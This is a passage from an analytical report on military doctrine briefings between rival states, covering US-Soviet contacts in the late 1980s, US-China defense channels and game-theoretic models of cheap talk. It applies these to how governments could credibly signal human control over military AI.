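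Rowny also asked Akhromeyev whether he really believed NATO would attack first. Akhromeyev replied that Soviet citizens learned this from childhood, and that Western conduct during the Russian Revolution and the German invasion of 1941 had reinforced the lesson. He thought it would take a new generation of commanders to change the attitude. American officials could take this fear into account when they planned exercises and deployments, even though one good conversation would not remove it.

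Unofficial talks that autumn discussed numbers in more detail. In September 1988, American arms control experts, some of them former officials, spent a week in Moscow with Soviet researchers. This was track two dialogue, meaning talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe* (1989), published in *Defense & Disarmament Alternatives*, describes a side meeting with military advisers to the Communist Party's Central Committee. An American asked whether Moscow would trade 20,000 tanks for 1,400 Western strike aircraft in a single step. "Sure, why not," one of the Soviets answered. The Americans also suggested steps the Soviet Union could take on its own before negotiations began, such as releasing data on its forces early, allowing Western surveillance flights over the Pact's border region, and making modest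 withdrawals from the area where the two alliances met. One adviser complained that the West had never reciprocated earlier gestures, but said such steps "must be considered". The Americans could not tell from this reply whether Moscow was already planning any such steps. Less than three months later, Gorbachev announced his unilateral troop cuts.

### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

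The agreement grew directly out of the contacts between Crowe and Akhromeyev. In their joint statement of July 1988, the two set up a working group of officers to study how to keep American and Soviet forces from endangering each other when they operated close together. Major General George Butler coordinated the American side and Major General Anatoly Bolyatko the Soviet side. After nine months of work, Crowe and General Mikhail Moiseyev, who had succeeded Akhromeyev, signed the result in Moscow on June 12, 1989. It was the first time military officers had headed such negotiations, according to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, published by a Stanford research center.

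*Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), printed in the United Nations treaty series, covers four kinds of peacetime conduct: straying into the other country's territory by accident or in an emergency, using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side's forces in an agreed "special caution area", and interfering with its command networks. The annexes list radio frequencies and signals. A crew that believes the other side's laser is endangering it must call at once, and the other side must investigate and switch the laser off if the danger is real. A joint commission was to meet at least once a year to review compliance. Either country could leave on six months' notice.

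American and Soviet officials said the agreement applied only to unintentional acts and was not aimed at cases like the Soviet shooting down of a South Korean airliner in 1983 (Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*). It also did not define a defensive doctrine. The officers had made progress by focusing on behavior that a pilot or a ship's captain could recognize and leaving the question of doctrine to further talks.

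Crowe took up that question the next day in a speech at the Voroshilov General Staff Academy, where Carlucci had spoken on the same subject in August 1988. Crowe told the Soviet officers that Americans had seen some changes but also contradictory signs. He said Gorbachev's announced cuts gave a further indication of what "reasonable sufficiency" might mean and would be an important step if carried out. But the Soviet Union would still have more equipment than all of NATO in many categories, and Crowe found it hard to see why legitimate defense required so much.

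He also explained why his own side needed a strong navy. The Soviet Union had long land borders and naturally stressed territory, while the United States depended on trade and allies overseas and needed secure sea lanes. He thought a Soviet officer in his position would have reached the same conclusions.

The Soviet leadership did not accept this. Akhromeyev, by then retired from the General Staff and advising Gorbachev, told the House Armed Services Committee on July 21, 1989, that the American refusal to discuss naval cuts was a serious obstacle to all other arms control. *House Hears Soviet Arms Concerns* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that Moscow suspected the United States of wanting to shrink the armies in Europe and then build up its carrier groups without limit. So a month after Crowe's speech, each side understood the other's position on naval power well enough, but they still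 disagreed.

The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, had called the hearing a chance to question a top Soviet officer "on our turf by our rules" (Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Soviet Army Official to Testify*). Some conservative members objected to giving the Soviets a platform, and Akhromeyev did use it to read a long statement that returned several times to his complaint about the navy. He also said that the Soviet Union would spend 77.3 billion rubles on its military, or 8.4 percent of its gross national product, while the CIA's estimates in those years were closer to 15 percent or more. The committee had other ways to test his claims. A committee report held by the National Security Archive shows that it had also taken evidence that year from a Soviet civilian analyst and from American specialists, including Edward Warner of the RAND Corporation, who had been at the Moscow seminar. Committee members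 traveled to the Soviet Union in August.

Crowe and Akhromeyev had agreed on a program of visits through 1990, by which time the Vienna seminar had opened a larger forum. The contacts did not end in a quarrel. In August 1991 Yazov joined the failed coup against Gorbachev, and Akhromeyev, who had supported it, killed himself days later. The Americans could not have learned from either man's explanations of Soviet doctrine who would be in charge of it three years later.

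### Nuclear doctrine among the five recognized powers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Their officials have met as a group since 2009 and take turns as coordinator. Like the delegates in Vienna, they found they lacked a common vocabulary, and in 2015 a working group led by China produced a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms. At a conference in Beijing in January 2019, the five agreed to explain their nuclear policies and doctrines to one another. They returned to the subject in London in 2020 and Paris in December 2021.

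Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only China says it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The other four keep that option. France says it would defend its "vital interests" but does not define them, and Britain is deliberately ambiguous about when and how it would use its weapons. Both policies leave the threshold for nuclear use uncertain on purpose, so a French or British official can describe them accurately and still leave out what a rival most wants to know. Questions are more useful with China. A visitor could ask, for instance, whether a conventional attack on Chinese nuclear missiles would count as first use.

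On January 3, 2022, the leaders of the five states jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and President Putin put its nuclear forces on special alert. The group survived, but its work moved down to experts, who met in Cairo in June 2023. In November 2024 Russia revised its published doctrine so that an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support would count as a joint attack by both. Experts from the five met in Dubai the following month, with China as coordinator, to discuss nuclear doctrine. The timing was good because Western officials could ask about a text only weeks old. They did not publish what they heard, so outsiders cannot judge whether Russia's answers added anything to the text.

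Britain took over from China as coordinator in 2025, ahead of the treaty's 2026 review conference. The exchange thus continued through the worst breach between Russia and the West in decades, though at a lower level and with no visible effect on the doctrines.

### The United States and China

The United States and China set up their main defense channels in the late 1990s. Senior defense officials began annual consultations in December 1997, and officers meet under a January 1998 maritime agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In the 2000s the two governments added the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, in which a Pentagon deputy assistant secretary meets a Chinese general. These talks come closest to a doctrine briefing, although Taiwan and recent incidents take up much of the time.

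In 2014 the two defense ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. One annex covers "major security policy and strategy developments", and another covers observing exercises. A companion memorandum sets rules for encounters between ships, and the two sides extended it to aircraft in 2015. The policy annex is the closest the two countries have to a standing arrangement for explaining military doctrine, but it is voluntary, and each government decides which developments to mention.

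That discretion is a serious weakness. The other side learns little from an official notice that a defense white paper has appeared, because it can read the paper itself. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in northern and western China, the most important change in the country's nuclear posture for decades. American officials complained that Beijing would not explain what the silos were for. China has been more willing to announce individual events. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. The notice reduced the danger that someone would mistake the test for an attack, but it did not reveal how many such missiles China meant to build or when it might use them.

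The United States and China have both cut off military contacts to express displeasure. On June 5, 1989, President George H.W. Bush suspended visits between American and Chinese military leaders because of the killings around Tiananmen Square. The Pentagon restricted contacts again in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and China detained the crew. China suspended contacts after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010.

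The longest recent break began in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China canceled the policy talks, the maritime safety meetings and planned calls between theater commanders, although the two governments had built these channels for tense moments. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The minister's successor, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018, refused to meet formally with Austin that June.

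Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume high-level military communication. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks met at the Pentagon in January 2024, for the first time since 2021, and in Beijing that September. Zagorski (2024), in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, classes the agreement as risk reduction, the category that includes hotlines, and treats confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs) as a separate and more demanding category. That classification fits, because the two sides restored the means to talk in a crisis but did not commit to explaining any particular policy.

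The restored contacts were still fragile. In July 2024 China halted a separate dialogue on nuclear arms control, citing arms sales to Taiwan, and in November its defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos for the same reason. Contacts picked up under the next US administration. The maritime safety group met in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii in November. Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, met Dong in Malaysia that autumn and said afterward they had agreed to set up further military channels. The two countries' defense channels were open at the start of 2026, but either country could still close them over a dispute.

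### Small meetings compared with the Vienna seminars

| Exchange | Chance to follow up | What the public learned | What happened when relations soured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna seminars | Questions in session, then years until the next seminar | Speeches, some figures | Russia sent no high-level delegation in 2021, but the others met |
| US–Soviet contacts | Several meetings in 16 months | Press conferences and testimony, with private remarks secret for decades | No suspension between 1988 and 1990 |
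| Five nuclear powers | Expert meetings at irregular intervals | Joint statements, little detail | Work continued at a lower level |
| US–China channels | Yearly talks when open | Short official summaries from each side | One side canceled and the talks stopped |

The American contacts with Moscow were most useful because the Americans could keep asking. Carlucci, Rowny and Crowe asked four Soviet officers much the same question between March 1988 and June 1989, and compared the answers with what Soviet forces did in the meantime. A delegate in Vienna who got a poor answer in October 1991 had to wait until 1998 for another seminar, although he could write to his counterpart or raise the matter in other meetings. A long gap would be a greater handicap in discussing military AI, which changes so quickly that the systems under discussion might be out of service before anyone could ask again.

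It is less clear that small meetings make people more candid. Chervov would hardly have admitted to 35 delegations that his country had only vague ideas about its own doctrine. But Yazov was guarded in a small meeting in Bern, while Major General Deim read out East German tank numbers to a full hall in Vienna. The aims of the speaker's government at the time mattered more than the size of the audience. Privacy seems to have helped mainly with admissions of weakness or confusion, which officials have good reason to keep from the press and allies.

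Private talks are also hard for outsiders to verify. Only a few Americans knew what Chervov had said, and no outsider could check Rowny's account or hold the Soviet government to it. Akhromeyev's spending figures were more doubtful, but he gave them in public, and any economist could dispute them. After meetings with China, each government usually issues its own short summary, and the two often stress different things. A reader may learn that Taiwan came up but not whether anyone answered a question.

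The larger forums have been harder to shut down. The 2021 seminar went ahead even though Russia sent junior officials, and no single member of the nuclear group can easily stop the other four from meeting. But having more members does not guarantee that an arrangement will keep working. Zagorski describes the Vienna Document as not operational during the war in Ukraine.

Governments suspend two-country channels to protest without doing anything more dangerous, because a suspension requires little sacrifice, is visible at once and is easy to reverse. China's leaders may also think that uncertainty about their forces helps deter a stronger opponent, in which case they give up little by canceling a briefing. American officials treat the channels as a safety measure that both sides need, while China treats them partly as a reward for good relations. If both governments valued the information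 they received, each would lose something by breaking off talks. The Soviet Union would have lost something by doing so in 1988, because Gorbachev wanted arms cuts and needed Americans to believe in his new doctrine.

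## When words between rivals carry information

Gorbachev needed Americans to believe in his new doctrine, but a Soviet leader planning an attack would have needed them to believe it even more. This is the main argument that doctrine briefings are cheap talk. Suppose one state keeps people in control of its weapons and another does not. If both would send equally polished officials to give the same reassuring briefing, the listener can't use it to tell which state it is dealing with. Long meetings and friendly answers don't help if the reckless state can offer them too.

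### Why rivals misstate their intentions

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that war is costly for both sides, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. If rivals fight because one misjudges the other's strength or determination, they could prevent the mistake by telling each other the truth. Fearon argues that they have reason to mislead each other because states want a good bargain as well as peace, and a state can often get a better bargain by exaggerating its strength or willingness to fight. It may also hide a capability that a rival could counter, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

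Fearon shows the effect with a simple model. State B may first announce which interests it would fight for. State A then decides how much to seize, and B decides whether to resist. If A seized less after a tough announcement than after a mild one, B would always make the tough one, however unwilling it was to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. Unless A chooses at random, it seizes as much as it would have if B had kept silent, and the risk of war stays the same.

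In July 1914, this logic led German officials to dismiss true warnings. On July 18, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German officials had already decided to treat such warnings as bluster. When reports came that Britain might join in, the German chancellor suspected another bluff.

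Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan is closer to the problem of military AI. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much its army had improved, and its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses. It could not correct the Russian mistake by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A government explaining its military AI faces the same difficulty when the most convincing evidence, such as test results, would also help a rival defeat the system.

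In Fearon's model, states want to look tough, whereas a state giving a doctrine briefing usually wants to look restrained. With military AI, a government may want to look both tough and restrained. It would like its rival to think that its defenses react faster than any person could, which would help deter an attack, but it would also like to reassure that rival by saying that a person approves every strike. A listener who cannot tell which motive is stronger does not know whether the briefing is more likely to exaggerate the speed of the defenses or the degree of human control.

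### How much a biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's. The speaker knows a fact and sends a costless message about it, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the speaker will, in effect, report only the range the fact falls in, rather than its exact value.

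In the standard textbook version, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener starts out thinking all values equally likely. Here the number stands for how much human control a state exercises, from 0, where software picks and attacks targets alone, to 1, where a person decides on every attack. The listener wants an accurate estimate, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be too high by an amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss grows as the square of the distance between the listener's estimate and the estimate that side wants. The bias is small if a state wants its rival to relax slightly more than the facts justify, and large if the state hopes to catch its rival unprepared.

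Exact reports cannot be credible here. If the listener believed them, the speaker would add b to the true number. If the listener then subtracted b, the speaker would add 2b, and so on. Vague reports avoid this problem. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that when the listener will believe only one of a few things, the only exaggerations available may be too large to tempt the speaker.

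The speaker can credibly use at most N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1 and b is the bias. With a bias of 0.02, the limit is five, because five messages give 0.8 and six give 1.2. With a bias of 0.1, the limit is two, because two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2. With a bias of 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, so the speaker is limited to one message and the listener learns nothing from it.

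| Bias b | Most distinct messages | Where one message gives way to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere |

With a bias of 0.1, the speaker can say only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The listener estimates 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A state whose true level is 0.3 would like its rival to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. A state below 0.3 prefers to admit that its level is low, because "high" would raise the rival's estimate too far.

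With the smaller bias, the ranges widen toward the top. A state that admits to very little human control can place itself between 0 and 0.04, while the most reassuring message covers 0.64 to 1. So when a speaker wants to seem careful, the listener can learn more from an admission than from a reassurance.

The model is in some respects more favorable to communication than real life. It assumes that both sides know the size of the bias, whereas real rivals have to guess it. Its formula also gives only an upper limit on how much information talk can convey, since a listener can always ignore everything. But the bias can vary by subject. Two governments that both fear an accidental clash have little reason to mislead each other about what a drone does when it loses radio contact, so even bitter rivals could have a useful briefing on that. They have much more reason to mislead each other about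 how fast they could strike each other's command posts.

### How far a clean briefing should move belief

Sometimes a listener has a simpler doubt, such as whether a rival requires human approval for strikes or only says it does. Suppose the listener puts the chance that the requirement is real at 0.6, then questions the rival's officials and finds no contradiction. Suppose also that a careful state always passes such questioning.

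If a deceiver always passes too, a clean briefing leaves the listener's belief in the claim at 0.6. But suppose a deceiver fails 30 percent of the time. The chance of facing a careful state that passes is 0.6, and the chance of facing a deceiver that passes is 0.4 times 0.7, or 0.28, so a clean briefing should raise the listener's belief to 0.6 divided by 0.88, or about 0.68. The chance of facing a deceiver that passes three independent briefings is 0.4 times 0.7 cubed, or about 0.14, so three clean briefings should raise the belief to about 0.81.

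The same arithmetic shows why a briefing has to be risky for the speaker. Before the first session, the listener has an 88 percent chance of ending at 0.68 and a 12 percent chance of finding a contradiction and dropping to zero. The average of these outcomes is 0.6, where the listener started, so a briefing can reassure the listener only if it also had a chance of alarming them. If the hosts rule out awkward questions to keep the atmosphere pleasant, they remove the listener's reason to believe the answers.

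Honest officials also contradict themselves sometimes. If a careful state does so 10 percent of the time, one consistent briefing raises the listener's belief that the state is careful to only 0.66, and one contradiction lowers it to 0.33 instead of zero. A listener should treat a contradiction or a vague answer as a reason to ask again. Yazov's answers in Bern, for example, may have been vague because the policy was still unfinished.

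The rise to 0.81 also depends on each session giving a new chance to expose a deceiver, and a rehearsed story takes this away. Suppose seven in ten deceivers have prepared a story that survives any questioning, and the first session exposes the other three. Later sessions expose no one, so belief stays at 0.68 however many are held. The same happens when one spokesman reads the same text each year, or when the listener has to submit questions in advance.

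Sessions are more independent of each other when they involve different officials, unscripted follow-up questions and new subjects. The Americans were therefore right to ask four Soviet officers much the same question in 1988 and 1989, although a disciplined general staff could have prepared all four. A listener can also misjudge how hard it is to deceive. If deceivers fail in only 5 percent of sessions, three clean sessions justify only a 0.64 probability that the speaker is honest. A listener who assumed 30 percent would be far too trusting.

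### Misunderstanding and deceit

Farrell and Rabin argue that words can inform even when lying carries no direct penalty. They imagine an employer deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low ability, she will tell the employer the truth about her ability. But if the demanding job pays more and nobody can monitor her performance, she will claim high ability regardless. Farrell and Rabin call a message "self-signaling" when the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

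Some statements about military AI could pass this test. A navy might tell its rival that its unmanned boats turn away when another ship comes within a certain distance. It would want the rival's captains to believe this only if it were true, because a false statement could cause a collision that neither side wanted. A statement that the same boats never fire without human approval might fail the test, because the navy could want its rival to believe it whether or not it was true.

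Farrell and Rabin apply a further test to promises about future conduct. A promise is "self-committing" if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. They illustrate the difficulty with two hunters who do best by hunting a stag together, although each can catch rabbits alone. The payoffs in that example can also describe two rivals choosing whether to keep human approval for strikes. If both keep it, each gets 9. If both automate, each gets 7. If only one automates, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

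Each side would keep human approval only if it were more than 87.5 percent sure that the other would too. After three independent clean briefings, the listener in the earlier example would be 81 percent sure and would still automate. After five, it would be 90 percent sure and would keep human approval. So a series of briefings can change a decision even if no single briefing would.

The promise to keep human approval is self-committing in this game, but it is not self-signaling, because a state that has already decided to automate gets 8 instead of 7 if it persuades its rival to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that players should not believe such promises. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of his argument but suspect that talking would still help the players coordinate a good deal.

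If automating alone is worth 10 instead of 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by automating no matter what the other does, even if it fully believes the other's promise of restraint. The case for briefings therefore depends partly on how much a force gains by removing human approval while its opponent keeps it.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that without credible signals, militaries and leading companies will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will take advantage of them. This fits the hunting game, in which fear keeps both sides from the result they prefer. Better signals would help much less if each side wanted to cut corners regardless of what the other did.

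### Reputation, private talks and second audiences

Anne Sartori, a political scientist, argues that states can make cheap talk credible because they deal with each other repeatedly. In her model in *The Might of the Pen* (2002), a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. States therefore have a reason to be honest even when a single lie would help them. Fearon accepts this as an exception to his own result when states deal with each other often enough in similar situations.

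Concern for reputation discourages lying only if others are likely to discover the lie. A state that bluffs in a crisis soon has to fight or back down, and everyone can see which it does. A false statement about human approval of strikes could go unnoticed for years, because outsiders rarely see who authorized them. The truth might come out only in a war between the two states, when a reputation for honesty would matter least. Governments can build a reputation more easily on smaller claims, such as a promise to publish a new directive by a certain date, but a deceiver could keep those promises too.

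Diplomats have drawn conclusions from private talks. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, found that about half of the inferences British foreign policy officials recorded between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. This doesn't show that their inferences were correct. In a published discussion of Trager's later book, Sartori adds that diplomats sometimes wrote to impress their superiors or to promote a policy they favored.

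Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that a private threat is easy to make but can harm the state that makes it, because the other government may come to see that state as an enemy and treat it accordingly. A state that cares little about an issue therefore has reason to keep quiet. In 1859, Austria privately rejected a compromise under which it and Piedmont-Sardinia would both have stood down their forces, and demanded that Piedmont-Sardinia stand down first. Because Austria was giving up an acceptable deal, other governments concluded that it was ready to fight.

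A doctrine briefing contains few threats, but it may contain unwelcome disclosures. Suppose an official says that his country's ship defenses will fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person's approval. The rival may respond by building weapons to overwhelm those defenses, so a state has little reason to say this falsely unless it is trying to look dangerous. The claim that a person approves every strike carries no comparable risk. Trager's reasoning and Crawford and Sobel's model therefore both suggest paying most attention to what the speaker would rather not have said.

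*Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) collects several reviewers' doubts about extending Trager's findings. Todd Hall notes that Europe's diplomats before 1914 shared an understanding of their profession's rules and aims that today's rivals may lack. Marcus Holmes observes that most of Trager's cases concern what a state intended to do within days, weeks or months. A policy on military AI has to last for years, through changes of government and technology, before a rival can safely rely on it.

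The number of listeners also affects whether a speaker tells the truth. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) shows that a speaker may be honest in public while lying to each audience in private. Suppose a state talks to a rival, which it wants to calm, and to an ally, which wants fast automated protection. If the state requires human approval, it gains 3 by convincing the rival of this but loses 1, compared with lying, by admitting it to the ally. If the state has automated its defenses, it gains 3 by convincing the ally and loses 1 by admitting it to the rival.

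In private, the state would sometimes lie to each of them. In public it has to tell both the same thing, and the truth leaves it better off by 2 in either case. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". The example works because a true reassurance is worth more than a false one. If calming the rival and pleasing the ally were each worth the same whether or not the claim was true, the state would tell both whatever suited the audience it cared about more.

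A second audience can also ruin an honest conversation. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement at a summit were public, leaders might speak to please the public and say nothing of substance. General Chervov's admission about Soviet doctrine, for instance, depended on privacy. For military AI, governments might do best to state their main rules in public, where allies and citizens will also hear them, and discuss gaps and failures in private.

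### Signals that a deceiver would not copy

Jervis distinguished signals, which a sender can manipulate, from indices, such as a country's population, which a sender cannot manipulate. A prepared briefing consists of signals, but an attentive listener may notice something like an index. For example, an operator might know the approval rule without glancing at a superior, or a lawyer and an engineer might separately describe the same procedure. Such clues lose much of their value once the side giving the briefing learns what the listener is watching for and trains its people to display it.

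A costly signal works when a careful state will make a sacrifice that a deceiver won't, and it doesn't require catching the speaker off guard. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a careful state and 6 to a reckless one. A gesture that requires giving up 8 separates them, because only the careful state will make it. If the values are reversed, no sacrifice separates them, because the reckless state will make any sacrifice the careful state would.

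Fearon (1997) described two ways to send such signals. A state can sink costs, accepting a loss up front regardless of what it does later, or tie its hands, so that it suffers a loss only if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply both to the fear that the United States might use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They find sunk costs unhelpful there. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it was strong enough to dominate them, so it would willingly accept the same loss.

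Tying hands looks better because an honest state expects no penalty. A government could publicly promise to keep human approval, so that voters or other countries would punish it for abandoning the policy. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments might also be unable to punish a state that had become overwhelmingly strong, and its leaders' aims might change as it gained strength. These objections apply less to a briefing on today's weapons, because breaking the promise would bring a smaller advantage and the state would still need other countries afterward.

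The evidence on such penalties is mixed. Trager's review cites survey experiments in which the public punished leaders for backing down from threats, especially specific ones, and work suggesting that leaders in most kinds of autocracy can face similar penalties. Many scholars question how much these penalties matter in real crises. Most of this research concerns threats, but Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that the fear of punishment can make assurances credible too. This does not make a promise in a private briefing more credible, because the public cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise it does not know about.

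In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory of costly reassurance, a state that wants only security can show this by making a concession that exposes it a little but would be too damaging to an expansionist state's plans. If the rival responds in kind, both can risk larger steps. Gorbachev's troop cuts are the usual example. Such reassurance is harder than making threats, because a determined state may lose nothing by making a threat that succeeds, while even an honest state gives something up when it makes a concession. A slower firing procedure that requires human approval could be such a concession, but a rival would have trouble verifying that the other side had really adopted it.

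The listener also has to recognize what the speaker is risking. When the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat visited Israel in 1977, his foreign minister resigned, and the Arab League later expelled Egypt. Yet Israeli defense officials feared a trick, and as Holmes recounts, Prime Minister Menachem Begin remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found that leaders sometimes overlook costly signals and give more weight to vivid impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on an adversary's weapons. A likable briefer may therefore win too much trust from a visiting minister but hardly persuade the minister's analysts.

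*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI policy. It adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. A state bears installment costs later, whatever it does, and can recover reducible costs if it behaves as it said it would. The table lists an example from the study for each kind of cost, with an assessment of whether a military that secretly planned to ignore its own rules could imitate it.

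| Kind of cost | Example from *Decoding Intentions* | Could a deceiver imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public commitment to test AI models | Yes, unless others can detect and punish a breach |
| Sunk costs | Large investments in test facilities | Usually, because a reckless force also wants weapons that work |
| Installment costs | Sustained verification of AI systems | Only if the verification would not expose it |
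| Reducible costs | AI models whose workings people can follow more easily | Less readily, if mainly careful users benefit from them |

Imbrie and his coauthors define a costly signal as one that leaves the sender worse off if it breaks its word. This definition fits tying hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a state incurs sunk costs whether or not it keeps its word. For example, a government could spend heavily on test ranges and still let commanders switch off human approval in wartime.

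The study's three cases are military AI and autonomy, American promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of language models. Its warnings about the last two also apply to armed forces. Governments can accidentally send signals that harm their own interests, as when talk of democratic values offends partners who don't share them. Companies may judge the consequences of a statement differently from the governments that buy their systems, so a supplier's boast about full autonomy could undercut an official's assurance about human control.

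CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises with competitors as well as allies. Officials from two rivals could work through an imaginary crisis and explain how each side would interpret the other's moves. One side might discover that a step it considered a painful concession would look like a trick to the other, as Sadat's visit did to some Israeli defense officials. Talking through these interpretations would make a later costly signal easier to recognize.

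### What talks yield without trust

Some benefits of a briefing, such as a shared vocabulary, do not require the listener to believe the speaker. American and Chinese experts in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University decided that each side would write a glossary of AI terms so that the other could tell exactly what it meant. The definitions in Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* are not official, but an official preparing a briefing could still compare the two lists to find words that would mislead the other side.

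A shared vocabulary also makes lying riskier. A government can later claim that by "human approval" it meant a general's approval of the whole operation, unless it has already accepted a definition that requires a person to approve each target. Governments may resist precise terms for this reason, so the terms they refuse to define could be worth as much attention as the ones they accept.

Patell and Guest classify private assurances as cheap talk but still see uses for diplomacy. Officials who meet regularly create channels for their governments to negotiate more demanding commitments. They can also learn whether the other side finds their promises credible. A government that expects questions about nuclear command and hears only questions about drone swarms has learned what its rival fears, even if the rival believed none of its answers. The personal contacts could also help after an accident,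 but China's cancellation of talks in August 2022 shows that governments may not let their officers use them.

Preparing a briefing can also force a government to settle its own policy. Before an official can tell a rival who may approve a strike, and what happens if that person cannot be reached, the defense ministry, the armed forces and the lawyers have to agree on the answers. They may discover that each had assumed something different.

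The officials may agree only on wording and leave practice unchanged. This would be harder if the officers who operate the systems helped prepare the answers, because they would know where the text differed from actual procedure.

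## How a listener can check what it has been told

A foreign government can rarely question the officers who operate a rival's weapons, so it has to compare what it hears in a briefing with what else it can observe. In the late 1980s, Western governments could compare Soviet doctrine with the number and location of Soviet tanks. A government briefed on military AI has less evidence, and much of it will come from records that the other side produced for different purposes.

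### What a mismatch can mean

Müller took a mismatch between doctrine and forces as a sign of deceit or bluff, but his own account of European defense suggests more innocent explanations. Defense ministers promise forces to their allies, and then cabinets and parliaments with other priorities decide how much to spend. Müller expected Germany to deliver what it had promised NATO and the European Union considerably later than its defense ministry had indicated, because the government wanted to balance its budget. He also noted that troops who must force their way into a country to stop a war need long-range transport, mobile headquarters and concentrated firepower, which an invading army needs too.

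A mismatch between a government's stated doctrine and its forces may have several explanations, but time can help the listener tell them apart. If the government is carrying out a slow reform, its forces should gradually come to resemble its doctrine, whereas a deceiver's forces will stay as they are or move further away from it. The Soviet case shows that the listener may have to wait a long time.

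### Soviet words and Soviet tanks

For a year and a half after the Warsaw Pact declared its doctrine strictly defensive in May 1987, Western observers saw little change in its forces. In *By Blood, Not Ballots*, Boll (1994) recalls a talk in the summer of 1988 in which General John Galvin, NATO's commander in Europe, said the only evident change in the Pact's tactics was a slight "defensive" delay before its offensive into West Germany.

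Records from the former Soviet bloc explain the delay. In *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* (2025), Kramer, a Harvard historian, shows that civilian advisers, rather than the General Staff, first proposed the new doctrine. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body, debated it in May 1987, Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov opposed any cuts that NATO did not match. Gorbachev sided with his foreign minister and said the doctrine had to be a program for restructuring the armed forces. Sokolov lost his post at the end of the month, after a young West German landed a small plane beside Red Square, but by the end of 1987 his successor, Dmitri Yazov, was working with other commanders to limit the doctrine's effects. In May 1988 the Pact's commander, Viktor Kulikov, drafted a report that called for a large buildup of airborne forces. One of Gorbachev's aides warned that Western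 governments would conclude that the Soviet Union opposed disarmament despite what it said, and Gorbachev had the report rewritten.

When Frank Carlucci questioned Yazov in Bern in March 1988, he was asking about a policy that Yazov was resisting. Carlucci was right that Soviet forces had not changed, but he could not have learned from Yazov how determined Gorbachev was to change them. A listener at an AI briefing could face the same problem if a defense ministry sends an official to explain restrictions that political leaders have imposed on the ministry.

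In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, delivered on December 7, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years, whatever other countries did. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. In all, about 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries, and the Soviet Union would cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from its forces between the Atlantic and the Urals.

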